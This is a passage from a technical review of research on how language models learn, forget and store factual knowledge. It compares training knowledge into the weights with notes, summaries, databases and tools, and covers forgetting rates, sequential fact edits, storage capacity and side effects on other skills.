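- later facts that someone writes into the weights in the same way
- deliberate attempts to remove it

The ability at stake is unaided ability, because the test is whether the model still answers correctly when it gets only the question.

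Knowledge supplied in the prompt doesn't outlast the conversation. Ordinary conversations involve no training, so further training and later writes to the weights can't disturb this knowledge, and leaving out the text removes it.

A saved notes file lasts longer. Training can't change it, adding a note leaves the old ones as they were, and deleting a note removes it completely if no copies exist. But the file doesn't change the model's unaided ability. It helps only if a program puts the right notes in the prompt and the model can still use them. Further training can damage the model's ability to use notes. Šnajdr and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for instance, had almost lost the ability to translate Kachin with help from its prompt.

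### Forgetting during pretraining

A model can forget a fact before its pretraining is over. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the pretraining text. Each passage appeared ten times in the same words, ten times in different words, or only once. As ordinary pretraining then continued, they tracked the probability the models gave to key phrases from the passages.

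Each encounter quickly raised the log-probability of these phrases, and the gain then faded. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t training steps after its peak, the results roughly fit

R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. Under this rule, the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down.

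Chang and colleagues describe this with a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, although they call it a power law. The line reaches zero at a definite point, whereas a power law would only approach it. They infer that a fact must come up again within a certain interval, or the model will never learn it, however long pretraining lasts. This could explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. However, they estimated the interval from the fitted line, and they expect the true interval to vary between kinds of facts.

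Repeating a passage in the same words gave a larger gain at first than paraphrasing it, even on reworded test sentences, but the model then forgot it faster. For the larger model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, a was 0.25 for exact phrases after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. When measurements ended at 2,000 steps, the two gains were similar.

Batch size, the number of texts the training program processes before each change to the weights, also mattered. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 to 128, each encounter with a passage raised the probabilities more, but the gain faded faster. They estimated that the gain would take dozens of times more tokens to disappear completely with the larger batch.

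Late in pretraining, the larger model forgot the same passages more slowly than it had earlier. By then each training step changed the weights less, and the difference disappeared when the researchers used the same step size throughout. How long a fact lasts therefore seems to depend on the training that follows it as well as the training that taught it.

Common measures of progress can miss this kind of forgetting. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained GPT-2 on about 13 billion tokens from one collection and then on about 49 billion from another. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text on average, kept improving on the first collection during the second stage. But the model became clearly worse at recalling names that were common in the first collection and rare in the second, and it recovered slowly.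 Common words are easy to predict and dominate the average, so perplexity can improve while the model forgets rare facts.

One remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old text into the new. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that combines a small amount of replay with a temporary rise in the step size. Models of 405 million and 10 billion weights trained this way learned from new collections of text and lost almost no performance on the original kind. Liao and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether the recipe preserves rare facts as well as it preserves average performance.

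### Twenty facts in a row

Someone who keeps a finished model up to date may make many small updates to its weights, each on top of the last. O'Neill and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-4B, using twenty invented facts like the one about Zorvathine. They trained a LoRA addition for one fact, merged it into the weights, and then trained the changed model on the next fact. In one version, the training data for each fact repeated a single statement in two fixed formats, while in another it contained 24 varied examples.

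They graded the answers both leniently and strictly. Suppose the question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and the model replies that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Lenient grading accepts this reply because it contains the fact, but strict grading rejects it because it doesn't answer the question. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can recite a fact but not use it.

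After a single write, this difference was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and only 3 to 4 with varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. But the difference fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points when the training data were 24 rewordings and simple recall questions, none of which worked out the fact's consequences. So the varied examples did more than give away conclusions that the test asked for.

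After all twenty writes, O'Neill and colleagues tested the model on the first nineteen facts. The table shows the share of strictly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Method for every write | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward version | 27% |
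| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse version | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, the results were 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

In the distillation methods, the teacher is the current model with the fact in its prompt. The student can learn from answers the teacher wrote, or write its own answers and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student's own answers worked better, perhaps because the teacher then corrects text the student would produce. The forward version gives more weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the reverse version to tokens to which the student does. All three distillation methods used the same varied prompts as the best fine-tuning method but didn't match it, so varied prompts alone weren't enough.

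Models also tended to forget less when trained with methods that let them use new facts. Across fifteen combinations of training data, method and type of update, a larger gap between how well a model recited a fact and how well it used it after one write was associated with lower accuracy after twenty writes (rank correlation −0.68).

One possible cause of forgetting is that successive LoRA additions overlap, so each new one disturbs the last. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the additions into separate directions. The penalty cut their average overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts was only slightly higher, at 46.7% compared with 44.4% without it. Even without the penalty, the overlap was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to reduce.

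### Why later writes matter more

In those experiments, every fact in a run had the same kind of training data, so the results can't show whether varied examples help a fact survive later writes or make writing it less damaging to earlier facts. To separate these possibilities, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact and then ten later facts, choosing the kind of data for the original fact and for the later ones independently. They did this for 24 original facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later facts were written.

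| Data for the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 percentage points on average. Using them for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, which is not clearly different from zero. In this experiment, whether the model retained the original fact depended almost entirely on how it was trained on the next ten. Teaching a model a fact with varied examples therefore can't protect that fact if someone else later trains the model carelessly.

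Varied examples may protect earlier facts simply because they change the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different examples. They also note that earlier research linked forgetting to how much training changes a model, but they did not control for the size of the change. This explanation would fit the pretraining results, in which smaller updates slowed forgetting.

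The experiments also used mostly facts that contradict the model's existing knowledge, and fine-tuning can behave differently on facts that don't. Even with the best method, fewer than half of the answers were correct after twenty writes, and a real collection of documents would need far more updates than that.

### Loss of access and erasure

When a model can no longer answer questions about a fact, its weights may have lost the information (erasure), or they may still contain it but the questions no longer bring it out (loss of access).

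O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts by tracking the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact. After twenty writes with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, 69% of the gain in log-probability from the original write remained. If the fact had been completely erased, almost none of the gain would have remained.

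Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. This suggests that when asked about an earlier fact, such as one about Zorvathine, the model often recalled a later one instead.

General damage to the model could also make it fail, and the writes did lower its scores on unrelated tasks. To see how much of its reasoning had survived, O'Neill and colleagues put each fact's sentence back in the prompt after twenty writes with varied examples. The model then answered 77.4% of the questions that required using the facts correctly. On invented facts it had never learned, its accuracy with the sentence in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9% over the twenty writes. The model could still use facts in the prompt fairly well, so much of its difficulty was recalling them without help. But these checks used models trained on varied examples,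 whereas the 54 failures came from models trained on repeated statements, so general damage may still explain some of those failures.

The likelihood result is also indirect. It is based on one sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

Other researchers have recovered lost behaviour. Hou and colleagues describe "spurious forgetting", in which a fine-tuned model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to an old task. Freezing the lower layers during training largely prevents this. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which old skills returned when prompts looked less like the new training data, or when researchers added part of a solution or even a meaningless string of text. In such cases, training has lowered the model's unaided ability but not its reachable ability, because some context still brings out the old behaviour.

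Knowledge can also remain in the weights after someone tries to remove it. According to work that O'Neill and colleagues cite, researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal vectors or by rewording the questions, and have reversed most of the direct edits in one set of tests. A model's failure to answer is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. Filtering a topic out of the training data avoids this problem because the knowledge never enters the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on the topic later, they only partly caught up.

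### Changing subjects and changing facts

Context-based methods don't overwrite the weights, but they can still lose earlier gains. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, and one that rewrites the prompt lost nearly all its progress in finance when it moved on to biology. Part of that drop may have come from wrong formatting rather than lost knowledge, because each subject required its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

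The same paper tests whether the methods can update individual facts. It uses four Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026, which give three stages, each with 500 changed facts for training. Separate questions cover other changed facts and a fixed set of unchanged ones.

At first, the results suggested a trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. The prompt-rewriting method did best on changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous answers had done best across subjects, but here its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

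Much of this was an artefact of the test. Many of the "changes" were only reformatted names or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no partial credit. An appendix repeats the experiment with real factual changes and finer scoring. In that version, fine-tuning didn't harm the model's knowledge of the unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones. Two reinforcement learning methods did somewhat better, reaching about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

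Each stage of training had only about 16 updates. Han and colleagues needed synthetic text many times as long as the original documents to make facts usable, so these results are weak evidence of how well weights could absorb the changes with more effort. None of the eight methods retrieved documents, although looking up the current article is the obvious way to answer a question about a fact that has just changed.

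Another test in the paper weakly favours learning in weights. The models had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, and they trained on the years 2015 to 2020 in order. The cautious form of fine-tuning raised accuracy on future years from near 50% to about 62%, while methods that rewrite the prompt got worse. With only 50 test reports per year, chance could account for much of the difference.

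### Summaries compared with training

Many coding assistants summarise a conversation when it gets too long for the context. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries with training the same knowledge into the weights. They tested both on ten conversations about software projects, written for the study by Claude Sonnet 4 and each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long.

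For the summary method, the researchers shortened the conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and repeated this twice more. Qwen2.5-7B then answered questions about the original conversation. For the training method, Claude listed the facts in the original conversation and its three continuations and wrote about 20 short exchanges on each. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these exchanges, about 18,000 per project, and then gave the model only the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

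| What the model had | User's preferences | Lessons from errors | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Third summary and latest work | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained weights | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Whole original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Most of the loss came in the first round of summarising, when accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. Summaries kept general preferences better than details such as the address of a database, which a summariser is likely to leave out.

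After each round, Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh LoRA addition on all the conversations so far, instead of adding to the previous one. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% over the rounds, but this doesn't show that knowledge in weights survives later writes, because no earlier fact had to survive one, as in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. Each round of training also used the original conversations, while the third summary was written from only the second summary and the latest work.

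Dennis and colleagues used only ten artificial conversations in one field and one model of modest size. They also chose how long to train the model based on its results on the test questions, which may have slightly inflated its scores. They did not measure its general abilities.

The most important missing comparison is with a model that uses a notes file or a search program. The training method began by producing a written list of roughly 900 facts per project, and a model that searched this list might have done as well as the trained one. So the result is good evidence that repeated summaries lose details, but not that weights keep them better than saved text does.

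Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study successive updates to a model's weights in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. Their model selects which of its layers to update for each new passage, and its training rewards learning that passage and penalises forgetting earlier ones. They report better learning and retention than with prompting, summaries or ordinary fine-tuning. In their test on short passages, however, "prompting" meant giving the model only the question, so that comparison can't show that storing a passage in the weights works better than putting it in the prompt.

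### Whether context can replace learning in weights

Researchers disagree about whether language models with long contexts and external memory still need their weights changed. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do. It compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories.

Their remedy is a period of "sleep" between sessions. The model activates unused weights and distils recent knowledge into them, so that the older weights can keep what they hold. It then "dreams" by generating its own practice text and training on it. Dennis and colleagues add that months of work on a project can outgrow any context, and that every saved note in the prompt takes up space the current task could use.

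Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026) argue in *Decoupling Memory from Context* for keeping memory outside the model. People can inspect and correct a text file, and another model can use it. Knowledge in weights belongs to one model, and adding it requires access to those weights and the equipment to train them.

Farhat and colleagues accept that rereading a growing notes file takes a lot of compute. Suppose each question adds a 100-token note and the model rereads the whole file every time. Over 1,000 questions, it will read about 50 million tokens of notes. If a program instead selects at most ten notes per question, the model will read at most 1 million, and the notes in the prompt will stay short even as the file grows.

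Their own system stores notes as a network of linked lessons and retrieves only those near the question's topic. In two tests of financial reasoning with Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 81% and 75%, compared with 85% and 78% for a method that rereads its whole file. It used 83% to 85% fewer tokens than that method to build its memory. In the second test, however, the model also scored 75% without any notes, so the system's memory brought no measurable benefit.

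Dorovatas and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting, while an external memory either grows without limit or discards details to save space. They also think a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its tasks. They therefore propose that a system learn quickly through context and external memory, and occasionally train the most general lessons into its weights.

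For separate facts that change often, the evidence favours saved text. Adding a note doesn't damage the old ones, whereas the best method in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment got more than half of the questions about earlier facts wrong after only twenty writes to the weights. The case for changing the weights is stronger when a task needs a skill that no note can supply, such as the counting task on which Petrov and colleagues' prefixes failed and a LoRA addition succeeded. The two sides also partly measure different things, since external memory can greatly improve the whole system's performance, but the model's unaided ability improves only if its weights change.

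Most systems still rely on context. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen for individual users, and in October Farhat and colleagues described deployed agents as largely static. In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model that edits its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) called this a possible turning point. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model, which has 27 billion weights, studied its own failures on maths problems. It then weakened an internal direction linked to answers that ran out of space, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. This research experiment aimed to improve a skill and didn't test whether a model can retain new facts from its users.

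## Whether facts in the weights help or harm other abilities

A model uses the same weights to store facts and to do arithmetic, read and code, so storing more facts could make it better or worse at other tasks. The relevant ability is mostly unaided ability on those tasks, but it is reachable ability when the model can consult a database, because the database's reply enters the context.

One view is that facts take up capacity a model could use for reasoning, so they should be stored outside it. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) concludes that developers should prioritise tool use over memorisation. In a talk with the same title, Odonnat (2026) quoted Montaigne's remark that a well-made head is better than a well-filled one. *Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that a model that gets better at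 memorising necessarily gets worse at learning from its context.

The opposite view is that reasoning depends on stored knowledge, which a search can't always supply in time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) calls memorising and generalising "jointly essential". *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use tools better when they have learned the manuals than when they must read them each time. A model also needs some stored knowledge to choose what to search for. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, a model could have come up with the search term "vegan" only if it had already learned that brandade contains fish.

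### How many facts fit in the weights

Researchers measure storage capacity in bits. One bit can specify one of two equally likely options, so specifying one of 100 equally likely occupations takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Houliston and colleagues prove a minimum model size by counting. A model with P weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. If N people each have one of V₁ birthplaces, one of V₂ occupations and so on, there are (V₁ · V₂ · …)^N possible sets of facts, and each set needs its own form of the model. Taking logarithms gives

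P ≥ (N / b) · (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …)

so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of people.

A computer may use 16 bits for each weight, but trained networks store much less information per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and counted how many the models could retrieve. *The Physics of Language Models*, a summary of their work, reports a limit of about 2 bits per weight, even with weights rounded to 8 bits.

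Morris and colleagues (2025) got about 3.6 bits per weight, but they measured how much of its training text a model memorises. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a news report on their work, explains that the more probable a model makes a text, the fewer bits one needs to encode that text with the model's help. If a strong reference model needs 40 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs only 10, the trained model must have memorised at least 30 bits of it. This method counts anything that makes the training text more predictable, whether or not the model could use it to answer a question, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many facts a model can retrieve.

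The invented people in Houliston and colleagues' experiments make a convenient example. Each has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which takes

log₂ 7 + log₂ 16,800 + log₂ 213 + log₂ 100 ≈ 31.2 bits

or about 7.8 bits per fact. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights holds 14 billion bits, enough for about 450 million people and 1.8 billion facts. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would hold about 810 million people. Both figures are generous, because they count only the four values and a real model also has to tell all those names apart.

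Houliston and colleagues' own networks stored less, roughly one bit per weight. To recall at least 95% of the facts, a network needed about 8.1 more weights for each extra fact. These networks had at most 600,000 weights, so the rate may not apply to large models. Facts that predict one another take less capacity to store. For instance, if people from one country tend to be older, a person's birthplace helps predict their birth date.

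Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, give an exact limit for a much simpler memory, a single square matrix with d rows and d columns. The matrix has to link each of p random input vectors to its own output vector, so that the right output scores higher than all the others. For large d, the most links it can hold is given by

p · ln p = d² / 2

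Each link specifies one of p outputs and so stores log₂ p bits, which makes the limit 1 / (2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight. A matrix with GPT-3's vector width (d = 12,288) could hold about 4.9 million links.

According to the theory, the best matrix stores so much by raising each right score only just above the strongest competing score. A classic method, which adds up one simple matrix for each pair of vectors, raises the right scores by widely varying amounts. The result of 0.72 isn't directly comparable with the 2 bits measured in transformers, which have many layers and non-linear steps.

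### Whether facts crowd out rules

A storage limit matters only if a model comes close to it. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) added facts to models stored in a compressed format that rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Their method moves each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so the original file can always be recovered. When they presented 10,000 facts instead of 1,000, the models absorbed about six times as much but still used only about 1% of the available capacity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by the training procedure rather than by capacity.

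Facts might still interfere with reasoning in a network that has room for both. Farné and colleagues study this in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Most training examples follow a hidden rule, and the rest have random labels that the network can only memorise. They compare this to English past tenses, where "jumped" follows a rule and "went" is an exception. Nothing in the data marks the exceptions, and the network has to recall them while applying the rule to new inputs.

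When a network is learning a rule, exceptions to the rule look the same as errors in the data. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which helps the network ignore errors. Farné and colleagues found that the penalty that works best for learning the rule can make the network lose the exceptions. With enough spare capacity and a suitable design, one network can both learn the rule and retain the exceptions well. In an experiment with images, the conflict between the two was much smaller in deeper networks that learned their own features than in simpler methods with fixed features.

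This counts against Roth and colleagues' claim that better memorisation necessarily makes a model worse in other ways. But random labels are only a rough stand-in for facts, because a model can use real facts in its reasoning but can do nothing with a random label except recall it.

### What a tool makes unnecessary

Houliston and colleagues also prove that a model with access to a database doesn't need more weights as the number of people grows. They describe a transformer with at most eight layers that can answer questions from any database in a given format. For the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it works as follows:

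1. It recognises from the wording that the question is about a birthplace.
2. It writes the start of a database request for a birthplace.
3. It copies the name from the question into the request, using an induction head.
4. The database returns "Germany", and the model copies this into its answer.

The size of this network depends on how many kinds of facts there are, such as birthplaces and occupations, not on the number of people or possible answers.

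In their experiments, small networks learned this method only when they had more than about 1,000 facts to handle. With fewer, networks with database access still memorised the answers, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more, they learned to write proper requests and could use databases they had never seen.

The proof assumes that the database is correct, that questions and requests follow fixed templates, and that one entry answers each question. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also concerns only recall, so it can't show that a model will reason better with the weights it no longer needs for storing facts.

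Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) make a similar argument about checking sums in *T1*. A model must judge whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1. With M = 1,000, there are about 2 billion such equations. The paper states that a nearly perfect learner without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, while a learner with a suitable tool does not need to memorise any.

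The second result assumes that the model and tool together already classify every equation correctly, which leaves nothing to learn, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The first result treats addition as a table of separate facts. A short program for addition makes no errors and stores none of the training examples, so the result can't apply to a learner that starts with the rule or can find it. This proof therefore doesn't show that a model without tools has to memorise every sum, though tools are clearly useful for sums that a model does badly.

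The experiments in *T1* are more informative. A Llama model with 1 billion weights got much worse at checking calculations as the number of three-digit sums increased, while one with 3 billion stayed reliable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference. On competition maths, the smaller model did better than a Llama model with 8 billion weights when it wrote several solutions to each problem, discarded those that failed a check by code and picked the best of the rest. This improves reachable ability, since the code does the calculations outside the weights.

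### Models trained with a separate store of facts

If memorising facts takes capacity away from reasoning, a model that never has to memorise them should reason better. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models that come close to this. They used a language model to find specific facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and put 54.6 million of them in a database. They then inserted a database request and the database's reply before each such fact in the training text.

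The training loss excluded the tokens of the database's reply, so the model learned when to make a request and how to continue after the reply, but was not trained to predict the reply itself. General knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, stayed in the weights, while the database held the names, dates and places.

The largest of these models had 382 million weights. When it wrote short biographies, a reference text supported 31.9% of its statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model with the same training data. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. On five tests of language understanding, the models with a database did about as well as the ordinary ones.

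In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, moving specific facts out of the weights didn't harm general language skills or noticeably improve them. The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning, because the models were small and the study did not cover questions that require several steps. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained without text on a whole area of biology, also scored no higher than ordinary models on general knowledge. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the database approach by replacing fixed-format entries with a searchable index and training the model to retrieve from it while it learns to predict text.

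Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did find better reasoning, but they kept the facts inside the model. They started from a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. They removed some experts and used the freed weights for a table called Engram.

The table holds vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. When the model reaches the end of a phrase such as "Princess of Wales", it looks up the matching vectors. It then reduces their influence if they don't fit the rest of the context and adds the result to the vector it is working on. The lookup takes very little computation, however large the table is.

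The models in the table below all trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion weights per token. The first two have 26.7 billion weights each, and the second has 5.7 billion of them in its lookup table. The third has 39.5 billion weights, including 18.5 billion in its lookup table.

| Test | Experts only | Lookup table | Larger lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
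| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge and reasoning) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the lookup table improved reasoning more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table reduces the work done in the early layers. Earlier research found that a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. With a table, a model can get much of this information at once and has more layers left for the rest of the problem. They also found that the vectors in layer 5 of the model with the table were most like those in about layer 12 of the model without it, which supports this explanation.

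They then switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the prompt. The table had therefore come to hold much of what the model needed to recall facts. However, the rest of the network hadn't trained to work without the table, which may have made the losses larger.

These results support part of each view. Handling stored knowledge seems to take up computation that reasoning could use, but the remedy was to store that knowledge in a better place within the model. The model learns the table's vectors in training, as it does its other weights, so the scores measure what it can do without outside help. Nobody can read or correct the table's entries as they could in a database. The table also stores common phrases such as "by the way", so not all of the gains come from facts.

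In smaller experiments with a fixed number of weights, predictions were best when the table took 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. With a larger table, the loss of experts began to outweigh the table's benefit. Cheng and colleagues also enlarged the table by adding weights instead of taking them from the experts. This left the MATH score unchanged and lowered the coding score, although they suspect that the model hadn't trained for long enough.

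### What reasoning takes from training

Knowledge that helps with reasoning may be mostly knowledge of methods. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It compared factual questions with three kinds of simple maths problems.

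The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, but a document that influenced the answer to one maths problem often had a similar influence on others of the same kind. The most influential documents for the maths problems often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. A model that can calculate a slope has probably learned the method from many worked examples, and doesn't need to have seen the particular numbers.

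This weakens the argument that a model must memorise many facts to reason. A database of birth dates could replace memorised birth dates without removing any of these methods. But simple maths problems contain all the facts needed to solve them, unlike the brandade question or a medical case in which a doctor has to realise that two symptoms point to the same disease. The study can't show how much stored facts matter for reasoning about problems that leave out some of the facts needed.

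Researchers have also tried to teach models methods before facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improved depended on the type of sequence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a warm-up on such data improved later training on ordinary text, code or maths, including in larger models. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so a model can evidently learn some useful skills without such facts. But the warm-up supplemented training on ordinary text, so it doesn't show that the text is unnecessary.

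Xu and colleagues provide evidence for keeping more knowledge about tools in the weights. They gave each tool its own token, then trained a model to name the tool from its documentation and to reproduce the documentation from the token. They also trained it to choose tools and reason about them. On a separate benchmark with about 2,000 tools, the model wrote exactly the right tool request 26.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for Qwen3-8B with retrieved documentation.

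Much of that gap may come from the search program, which found exactly the right tools for only 30.6% of the requests. The extra practice probably helped too. Still, the result fits the argument that a model must know enough to ask, since a request for help often doesn't resemble the manual of the right tool. Even a system that moves all its other facts into a database benefits from having in its weights which databases exist and what they contain.

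### Side effects of adding facts later

Adding facts after pretraining can harm a model's existing skills. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts already in its weights and new ones. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. One explanation is that such training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Sutradhar and Roger's models may have learned something similar, since they accepted invented minerals as real after training on one false fact.

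The damage can extend beyond factual questions. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and SmolLM models with 135 million to 8 billion weights on up to 50,000 facts. Odonnat reports that this lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description. Teaching the same models to look the facts up had little effect on these scores and took far fewer training steps, as one would expect, because a format for requests is much less to learn than 50,000 facts.

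Roth and colleagues' evidence for a conflict between memorising and learning from context is mixed. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen to write tool requests and tested them with worked examples in the prompt. The version with 7 billion weights got clearly worse at school maths, but showed no similar decline on BIG-Bench Hard. The version with 1.5 billion weights didn't change on either test. A decline in one model on one of two tests doesn't establish a general conflict, and the decline could be ordinary forgetting caused by training on a narrow task.

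Liu and colleagues measured side effects over a longer series of updates, writing six sets of new material into a model one after another and mixing in earlier sets each time to prevent forgetting. This preserved most of the added knowledge but did not protect the model's original skills. Scores on three of four general tests ended 3.0 to 4.7 points lower. The score on the fourth, HellaSwag, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 after the first set.

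The choice of test can hide such losses. When Liu and colleagues tested their models' predictions on text from the same collection as the rehearsal material, adding facts seemed to do no harm. They therefore relied on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that the rehearsal never used, and there the models got worse. The loss was smaller in a large model. For about the same recall of new facts, perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 1.29 points in a model with 27 billion weights and by 3.07 points in one with 1.7 billion. The comparison is rough because the two models have different designs and the large one had only a single run.

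Some kinds of training harm a model's existing abilities less than others. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA usually taught models less about code and maths than full fine-tuning did, but preserved more of their other skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same improvement on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones.

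Both studies were mainly about teaching skills, so their results may not carry over to facts. Reinforcement learning alone is a poor way to teach an unfamiliar fact, because the fact can't appear in the model's own answers until something supplies it. LoRA may also store facts less efficiently than an update to the full matrices. Liu and colleagues kept every weight within its rounding range and compared full-matrix and low-rank updates that did equal harm to other skills. The full-matrix update stored 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as the low-rank one.
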